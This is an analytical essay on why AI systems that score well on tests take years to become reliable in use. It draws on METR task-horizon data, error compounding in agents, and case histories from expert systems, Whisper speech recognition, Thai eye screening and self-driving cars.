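On this model, the deployment gap is a delay. If agents can complete tasks of a given length half the time, later agents will complete them 99% of the time once the task length agents can handle has doubled about six more times. How soon that happens depends on how long each doubling takes and on whether the model is right.

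### What the measured horizons show

METR publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success, so its data can be used to check Ord's model, which predicts that the 80% horizon will be about 32% of the 50% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so its ratio was at most 19%. The ratio was also below 32% for the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, however, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

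Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The success rate becomes 0.5 to the power (t/T50)^c, where c is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls. Hamilton estimated c at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For the same T50, a lower c means more failures on short tasks and fewer on very long ones.

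The change matters most at high success rates. Applying both curves to an agent with a T50 of 16 hours shows this.

| Success rate wanted | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, Weibull curve with c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

With the Weibull curve, the firm that wants eight-hour tasks done correctly 99% of the time must wait for about nine doublings instead of five. That would take roughly three years if each doubling takes four months, and more than five years if each takes seven. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons can differ twentyfold, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

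An agent's overall failure rate can fall over time even if the agent doesn't get steadier as it works. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 70% chance. The agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. Its overall failure rate drops from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second, although the rate for each kind of task is constant, because a larger share of the tasks that remain after the first hour are easy.

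Zhao (2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish a failure rate that falls during a task from a mixture of tasks with different constant rates, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice in two runs of a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls, the single two-hour success is more likely. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly pointed to a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising rate, but in the newer data this pattern disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that a longer task behaves like a continuation of a shorter one, which nobody has checked on these data.

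### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

At the other end, METR has too few tasks that the best agents fail. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because estimates for old models went down and those for some recent models went up.

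Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Between two and 30 minutes, a small change in an agent's success rate can also change its time horizon a lot, so a figure such as Opus 4.5's 27 minutes warrants caution.

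The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the more basic complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% standard does not address reliable performance at all. He is right that a 50% success rate is not reliable, but the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly, which suggests that reliability on these tasks has been improving too. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same pattern but has not been able to test this.

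METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions and a program can score them. Their lengths are based on how long they took skilled people who were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one a new contractor could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less. In November 2026, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

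OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate per hour, as in Ord's first model, doubling the length would have cut success from 46% to about 21%, a much larger drop than the one observed. A mix of tasks with different failure rates would explain the difference, and OpenAI's breakdown shows such a mix. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

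These rates put T50 for OpenAI's research at around two or three hours, far below METR's latest figures for its own tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing, because the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. Four months of estimates from one company can't establish a trend, but they reflect the deployment gap more directly than any set of well-defined tasks does.

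### Errors within a run

METR's data show whether an agent finished a task, but not where it went wrong. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) counted errors at each step of artificial tasks of adjustable length. Nine models kept account balances, tracked a variable through a series of changes, edited a string of text, or followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. A program checked the answers from all 10,664 runs. Seven of the models always succeeded on chains of two links, but on chains of 16 links the best of the nine succeeded a third of the time.

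Larger models were only somewhat more accurate. The correlation between accuracy per step and the logarithm of model size was 0.36, so size accounted for about 13% of the variation. The comparison included only six models, so a correlation this strong could easily be chance, and model size is only one part of scale.

Accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last. It could fall this way without the models getting worse at later steps, because one wrong balance can make every later balance wrong even if the model does each new sum correctly. Mittal found that models rarely recovered from a first error. That error tended to occur about a third of the way through, so an agent checked only at the end would waste most of its run.

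When Mittal shortened the record of earlier steps that a model could see, which is a common way to save money, success fell faster as tasks got longer. This suggests that seeing their earlier work helped the models more than the extra text hurt them.

The study is weak evidence about present agents. Most of its models date from 2024, and several were small or cheap versions even then. Its forecasts for real agents also don't follow from its formula. Mittal reports an average accuracy of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Averaging over very different models and tasks might explain a higher figure, but the paper doesn't derive its figure that way.

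### Checks, retries and shared mistakes

Engineers can improve these odds without changing the model. In the 100-step task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of success. If a test at the end reliably detects failure and the agent may start again twice, its chance rises to 75%. If the engineers instead divide the task into ten stages, test each one and allow three attempts at each, it rises to 99%. The agent also needs fewer steps with this method, about 110 on average instead of about 200, because after a failure it repeats only one stage.

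An imperfect check can still help. If a check after every step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent redoes each failed step once, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.11%. The agent then completes the task 90% of the time, about as often as an agent without checks whose model is ten times more accurate.

All of this assumes that errors are independent. Suppose half the agent's errors come from misreading the returns policy, and the checker is another copy of the same model that misreads it the same way. The checker still catches nine in ten of the other errors, but success drops from 90% to 57%. Retrying doesn't help with the misreading either, because the agent will make the same mistake again. Retrying also can't reverse a payment that the agent has already sent to the wrong customer.

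A checker that works differently from the model can catch errors that a second copy of the model would miss. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, cites a travel-planning test in which GPT-4 produced acceptable itineraries 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and reasoning models combined with outside programs that checked the constraints reached about 65%. The review also describes a study of ten leading agents in which generating more candidate answers did not reliably help, because the agents could not tell which candidate was right. Pass@k measures what an agent could achieve if a perfect judge chose among its answers, so a user without such a judge will get worse results.

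A person can be that judge, like the employee who checks refund drafts and redoes the wrong ones. This saves labour whenever the time to check the result, as a fraction of the time to do the task, is less than the agent's success rate. At OpenAI's 35% success rate, an agent saves labour on a six-hour task if a researcher can check the result in less than about two hours.

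## Earlier AI systems: expert systems, speech recognition and eye screening

The arithmetic of compounding errors shows how much a better model or a better check would help, but not whether anyone will manage to build one. Engineers faced the same problem before language models, with systems that did well on tests and then disappointed users. The records of expert systems, speech recognition and eye screening are long enough to show what people tried, how many years it took and which faults remained.

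### Expert systems and Cyc

Programmers usually wrote an expert system's rules after long interviews with specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In one test, outside specialists judged treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written them. They accepted MYCIN's plans 65% of the time, slightly more often than those of any Stanford specialist in the test. Another program, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

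These programs failed outside their narrow fields. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called them "brittle" in 1983 because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually didn't detect their own limits. For a patient with cholera, he wrote, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were up. Any doctor would know to replace the fluids.

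Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's complaint and offered an explanation. They argued that when people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on general knowledge. This includes both what an encyclopedia contains and what it leaves out because every reader knows it, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People also borrow ideas from unrelated fields, as when a doctor with a difficult case thinks of the infection as an enemy to contain. An expert system can do neither. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on the same project, gives the example of a program whose rules are useful for skin diseases but worthless for anything else. Unless told that inanimate objects don't get diseases, such a program could treat the rust on a car as a rash.

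Lenat proposed writing the missing knowledge down. His team planned to spend about ten years building one large store of facts and rules of thumb, called Cyc, and expected the work to get easier as the store grew. Someone adding a fact could copy a similar one and change the details, and the program would eventually suggest the changes itself. Lenat (1995) later wrote that the plan was for Cyc to contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to gather more through language understanding and machine learning. He also wrote that he and Shepherd had started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success".

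An example from the 1985 paper helps explain why the work was slow. Lenat and colleagues found six things that "Grebes have small wings" could mean, and each needed its own kind of entry. For instance, the wings might be short in centimetres, short for a water bird, or short compared with the rest of the grebe. In the article they were encoding, the sentence meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of other water birds.

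Machine learning did not take over on schedule. In 2021 the company behind the project, Cyc (2021), still described a large team that had spent 35 years "painstakingly" writing tens of millions of rules. The number of rules measures effort, but finding out whether they cured brittleness would require counting how often Cyc copes with situations that nobody foresaw.

Language models have since learned much of this everyday knowledge by predicting text, and a current chatbot will explain that a car with brown spots has rust. This came nearly four decades after Lenat identified the problem, and it took far more computing power than anyone could have bought in 1985. Lenat had expected the opposite order, with a program needing a large base of knowledge before it could learn much from reading. McCarthy's other complaint still stands, since a refund agent can give a wrong answer with full confidence.

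Cyc is weak evidence against engineering in general. XCON's hand-written rules worked because the job was narrow and the company kept updating them. Lenat's team tried to cover a broad range of knowledge by hand, which is much harder than making a program dependable at one job. A shop that needs its agent only to handle refunds is closer to XCON's situation than to Cyc's.

### Speech recognition

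Speech recognition improved through scale as well as engineering. From the 1980s until about 2010, most systems were statistical. They estimated from recordings how likely each sound and word was to follow the last, then searched for the words that best explained the audio. Neural networks then replaced these methods, and improved as developers gave them more recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) traces the growth in training data. With three hours of data, neural networks only matched the older methods, but with 2,000 hours, in 2011, they made 30% fewer errors. A leading system used 12,000 hours in 2015, and another used 162,000 in 2018.

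Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In 2015 the developers of the Deep Speech 2 system reported a rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech, a set of clear audiobook recordings, against 5.8% for people. They suspected that general systems had little room left to improve on clear read speech. By 2021 the best system had reached 1.4%. Yet on other kinds of recording, systems trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person.

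Radford and colleagues think this happened because the test measured different skills in people and machines. A person who transcribes an audiobook for the test usually hasn't practised on hundreds of hours of similar audiobooks, but the systems had. To remove that advantage, the researchers trained their own system, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of internet audio, without using the training recordings that came with the tests. They then compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had trained on LibriSpeech and matched Whisper's error rate on that test.

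| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (the standard test) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Sentences read by volunteers | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Telephone calls | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of all 13 other test sets | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The two systems did equally well on the standard test, but Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on other test sets. Some of that difference may come from the scoring. Radford and colleagues wrote software to ignore harmless differences, such as "you're" for "you are", and developed it while looking at Whisper's mistakes. It favoured Whisper more than another group's scoring software did on the telephone calls and newspaper text, but the choice of software made little difference on most of the other sets.

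Varied training data seems to explain much of Whisper's advantage. Its smallest version, with only 39 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), had an error rate of 6.7% on the audiobooks, but on other recordings it roughly matched the best system trained on LibriSpeech. Many systems trained on LibriSpeech beat Whisper when background noise was faint, but all of them did worse than Whisper once simulated pub noise was loud enough.

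More training data also helped, but with diminishing returns. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized version on fractions of their collection, and its average error rate in English fell from 30.5% with 3,405 hours to 14.4% with 13,621 hours and 10.9% with 54,486 hours. The full collection was 12.5 times as large as that last fraction, but using it lowered the error rate by only one more percentage point. Increasing the model's size also brought diminishing gains in English, while performance in other languages kept improving.

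English speech recognition may have been approaching human accuracy. On 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers working without software were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper. Deep Speech 2 had apparently reached human level on audiobooks seven years earlier.

These experiments don't fully separate the effects of the data from those of the design. Radford and colleagues suspect that some of Whisper's robustness comes from the part that writes the transcript, which works like a language model and can use the surrounding words to interpret unclear audio, but they had not tested this. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that large and varied data can substitute for careful selection, but Whisper's developers did a fair amount of selection. They filtered out transcripts that other speech programs had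 written, inspected the worst sources by hand and briefly retrained the model to stop it from guessing speakers' names.

Longer recordings needed more engineering because Whisper handles only 30 seconds at a time, and a mistake in one segment can cause errors in the next. Fixes in the software around the model, such as better detection of silence, cut the average error rate on long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%. Larger models steadily reduced confusion between similar-sounding words, but Whisper could still get stuck repeating a phrase, drop the first or last words of a segment, or write something unrelated to the audio.

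Invented text is especially dangerous in medicine. Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more* describes reports that Whisper had made up racial remarks and medical treatments. A doctor may notice a garbled word but miss an invented treatment, which can read naturally. The average error rate doesn't reflect this danger because it gives every wrong word the same weight, whether it is "the" or the name of a drug.

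It also hides differences between speakers. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems and found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In 2022, Whisper made less than half as many errors as wav2vec 2.0 on interviews with African American speakers. But the comparison had no matching interviews with white speakers, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the groups narrowed. In Whisper's tests on long recordings, the same collection of interviews remained the hardest of seven sets. Even with all the fixes, its error rate was 19.1%, almost twice the average.

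Differences between languages were easier to explain. Whisper's error rate halved with every 16-fold increase in the training data for a language. A language with 1,000 hours would need about 16,000 to halve its errors, and most languages had fewer than 1,000. More scale could in principle close this gap, but only if people have recorded and transcribed that much speech.

### Eye screening in Thailand

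In Thailand, most of the problems with using Google's eye-screening model came from outside the model. It screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. The country had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away. Results typically took one to two weeks, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), a study of how nurses used the model. The model could identify the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

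An earlier accuracy test in Thailand, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), had used 25,326 "gradable" photographs, meaning ones clear enough to judge. Many photographs taken in the clinics were not clear enough. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), nurses told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurses could see no sign of disease, and some nurses wasted time retaking or editing the photographs.

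Slow internet connections caused further delays because the photographs had to reach Google's servers before the model could analyze them. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that her clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

A model can therefore be accurate and still leave many people without an answer. Suppose it gives no result for 20% of patients and is right about 95% of the rest. Only 76% of all patients then get a correct result, although the published accuracy is 95%. Google designed its model to reject poor photographs instead of guessing, which is a mild way to fail. If the model accepted more of them, some patients would be spared a journey, but it might miss disease in others.

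Most of the fixes Google considered were changes to the clinics' routine. For example, nurses could learn to use their own judgement in borderline cases. Engineers could also make the model more tolerant of imperfect images. Google later concluded, in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, that the quality of training data matters more than its volume and that the data should reflect real conditions. Training on additional clear photographs of eyes would not have helped the model much with images taken in dim rooms.

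Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported much better results. They used the model to screen 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, with specialists checking every photograph as a safeguard. The model identified 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

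These results don't prove that Google had fixed the problems the nurses described. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside it. So the model was accurate and the clinics were struggling to use it during much the same period. The study also excluded patients if staff could not photograph both eyes. Staff referred 31.5% of the remaining patients to a specialist, some only because their photographs were unreadable or their eyesight was poor.

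Better equipment may reduce that problem. AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a test of a different system in a busy clinic at an Israeli hospital. One operator with an hour's training got results for 245 of 256 patients in ordinary room light. The test used an automated camera, which could account for much of the improvement. The setting also differs from a Thai primary-care clinic, and AEYE Health sells the system.

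Use of Google's model has grown steadily. Google's *The Check Up* reported close to 100,000 patients in 2022, at a rate of 350 a day. The worldwide total passed 600,000 screenings by October 2024, according to Google, and one million by March 2026, according to Google Research. In 2025, Google and its partner Perceptra announced that they aimed to support about one million screenings in Thailand over ten years. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, which would require about 2.7 million screenings annually. The partnership's target averages about 100,000 a year, less than 4% of that number.

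The number of screenings also doesn't measure how many people kept their sight. Screening helps only if patients with signs of disease then get treatment. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend specialist follow-up appointments. Attendance is closer to what a health service wants than accuracy on photographs, but it still doesn't measure blindness.

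### Missing failures and mixed causes

Failed systems are harder to study because companies have little reason to write about them. *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy*, in The New Indian Express, covers a British evaluation of eye-screening programs on more than 200,000 patient visits. Of the 32 programs initially considered, only eight met the criteria for the final analysis. The other 24 may have been inaccurate, or their makers may have been unable or unwilling to take part, so the eight programs' results are a poor guide to how such programs usually perform.

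IBM's attempt to use its Watson system in medicine is one of the better-known failures. Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* recounts that Watson wasn't practical or flexible enough to use widely, despite millions of dollars of investment, and that IBM eventually sold it off in parts. Watson was already famous when it failed, but there may be no public record when a hospital quietly stops using a little-known program.

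This can make success look much more likely than it is. Imagine that companies try to make 100 AI systems useful and succeed with 20. If every success leads to a published account but only one failure in ten does, a reader will find 20 successes and eight failures. The success rate will appear to be 71% instead of 20%.

The successes are also hard to attribute to one cause. Whisper's developers used more data, and more varied data, than most of their predecessors, but they also filtered it, chose a different design from wav2vec 2.0 and adjusted the surrounding software. Their tests with fractions of the data are more informative than the overall history because the developers kept the model's size and design fixed. In the Thai clinics, a better camera, a faster connection or a new rule for borderline cases could each have reduced delays without any change in the model's accuracy. Cyc relied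 almost entirely on human engineering, but nobody ran a version with the same rules and modern computing power.

Histories like these can show that a deployment gap sometimes closes and give some idea of how long that can take, but they aren't enough to estimate the odds for a new system. The record of failures is somewhat fuller for driverless cars, because California requires companies that test them to report their collisions.

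## Self-driving cars

Driverless cars have one of the longest public records of any attempt to turn an AI demonstration into something that works unattended. In March 2004, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered just over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in November 2007, six finished a race through mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired several of the engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

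Many forecasters then expected self-driving cars to come into wide use around 2020. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016, Ford was planning a fleet of cars without steering wheels for 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

In October 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype, and in October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix. The forecasters were nearly right about when a service would exist but badly wrong about how many people could use it. Waymo took almost six more years to reach 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

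In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is usually the right response to a collision, but this time the pedestrian was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

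Tesla started a limited robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety operators in the cars and removed the operators in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. By mid-November 2026, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, which cautions that a registered car may not be carrying riders. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly two million miles without supervision by the end of September. That is less than 1% of Waymo's total.

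### The march of nines

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so a car can perform well in a demonstration without meeting the situations it can't handle. If there were 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, each occurring once in ten million miles, a car that couldn't handle any of them would fail about every 10,000 miles. Its engineers would see only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds in a million miles of testing, and about 630 in ten million. They would need roughly 100 million miles to see nearly all of them.

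In a 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, described improving reliability as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine. Karpathy said that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes the same amount of work again, and that Tesla got through two or three nines in his time there. Rabanser and colleagues expect the same pattern for software agents.

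Even if the work for each nine is constant, the evidence is not. Showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many miles. Fatal crashes are the hardest case because human drivers have so few of them, about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles in the United States, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Suppose that a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than 1.2. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm is about 3. The company therefore needs

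m = 3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

without a single fatal crash. One such crash, even if another driver caused it, would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles. To show that its cars are ten times safer than that, the company would need 2.5 billion miles with no fatal crash at all.

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At least one had been in a fatal crash, in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco. Waymo accepts that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. The total also combines miles from many versions of the software, and the older miles may be a poor guide to how the current version drives.

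Milder crashes are more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner, but early results can still mislead. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people normally report to the police in its first million driverless miles. The national rate for human drivers is about 3.3 per million miles. With only two collisions, the true rate for Waymo's cars could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, which means they could have been much safer than people or twice as dangerous.

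A growing fleet makes each new nine of reliability quicker to test. Waymo reached its first million driverless miles about 14 years after Google's project began, and its total has since grown tenfold roughly every 17 months. Engineers can also simulate rare situations instead of waiting for them. For example, *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes estimating a car's accident rate from 118 carefully chosen 15-second test cases. But a simulation can only test situations that somebody has thought to include, so Cruise's engineers could have tested for a pedestrian under the car only if they had thought of it.

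### Larger models and more data

The best public evidence on scale comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025), a study by Waymo researchers. They trained 84 models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Given five seconds of data on road users' positions, the road layout and traffic light states, each model predicted how the road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The models' errors fell along a smooth curve as the researchers increased computing power more than a hundredfold.

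Several earlier studies had found that better predictions often didn't make a better driver, so the researchers had the models drive a given route in simulation for 30 seconds at a time, among other road users, some of which reacted to them. They counted a run as a failure if the model caused a collision or went much further or much less far than the human driver had. Models trained with more computing power also failed less often.

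However, the curve fitted the results better when the researchers added a constant, a number of failures that more computing power would not remove. This matters a great deal for the march of nines. Suppose a model fails 100 test runs, ten of them because of the constant, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the rest. After three such increases, the model still fails about 21 runs, and it will never fail fewer than ten. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their constant came mainly from too little data, overlapping examples and an overly simple description of each scene. If so, better data and sensors could lower it, but they left that question for later studies.

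They also found that, for the same amount of computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more examples, perhaps because most driving is repetitive. Some of those examples can come from watching other road users. Ten miles of this taught the models about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers.

The simulation started from a scene that other software had already interpreted, so the study doesn't show whether scale would help a car recognise a flooded road. The study also counted both crashes and overly timid driving as failures. It is good evidence that scale improves driving decisions, but not that scale alone could make a car safe enough to operate without a driver.

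### Sensors, maps and people on call

Waymo combines its models with a lot of other engineering. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, its latest cars carry 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with laser light. A lidar can detect a pedestrian in dark clothing whom a camera might miss. Waymo also maps an area in detail before offering rides there, so the car has the expected locations of lanes and traffic lights. Some of this engineering was temporary, as Sutton might have predicted. The latest cars have about 42% fewer sensors than the previous generation, though mostly because each sensor has improved.

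When a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, it can request help from a remote worker. Waymo says these workers supply information and the car remains autonomous. Karpathy, however, told Patel that companies haven't removed the person but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", although he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. The cost of this help depends on how often cars request it. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, one worker could help perhaps 20 cars if their requests were evenly spread.

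In practice, requests for human help may all come at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some asked for confirmation first. The requests piled up, leaving cars standing in the road. The shop in the earlier examples could have the same problem if its refund agent sends doubtful cases to staff, because a courier strike would make thousands of cases doubtful on the same day.

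Tesla and Waymo offer a rough comparison between scale and engineering. Tesla relies on cameras, without lidar, and trains its models on data from its customers' cars. Karpathy considers this approach more scalable, though he helped to build it. Waymo, with more sensors and far fewer cars, had a public service without safety drivers more than five years before Tesla did. Tesla's huge supply of data was evidently not enough by itself to close the gap quickly. But if Tesla's cars prove as safe as Waymo's, some of Waymo's sensors will have helped it launch sooner without being permanently necessary.

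### Narrowing the task

Both companies also made the problem easier by choosing where to drive. Tesla's zones cover only parts of cities, and its cars there mainly use slower roads and mostly avoid highways, according to UA.News. Tesla says it may let customers' own cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside those zones. Waymo started in sunny suburbs with wide streets and gradually added harder places. Its published safety figures still exclude freeways, where it has driven few miles, and come from cities with little or no snow.

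Limiting where a car drives can be an easier way to deal with a rare situation than training a model to handle it. A car that never leaves Phoenix doesn't need to drive on ice. This limit is reasonable for a taxi company, because passengers crossing town don't need a car that can cross a mountain pass. It makes the car less useful to someone who wants to replace the family car.

It is hard to say how much of the success depends on this, because the companies don't publish results from outside their areas. The distance driven gives some idea of how narrow the solved problem is. Waymo added roughly 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, its full-year total would be about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. Karpathy, whose stricter standard is that people no longer need a driver's licence, told Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done".

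Within its areas, though, Waymo provides a real service. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars now drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride, so a company can remove the driver long before its taxis are cheap.

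### How safe the cars are

The most detailed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. Its researchers published their method in a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, and the company has since extended the figures to 271.3 million. They start with the crashes that operators must report to the US road safety regulator, regardless of fault. They estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance from police records in the same counties, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The table uses Waymo's counts and rates up to June 2026.

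| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| Any injury, vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Any injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 |

The smallest improvement in the table is in rear-end crashes, which often only the driver behind could have prevented. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed federal reports from all operators of automated cars between 2021 and 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as the driverless car hit another vehicle. Jang found no sign in the data that the driverless cars provoked these crashes by braking abruptly.

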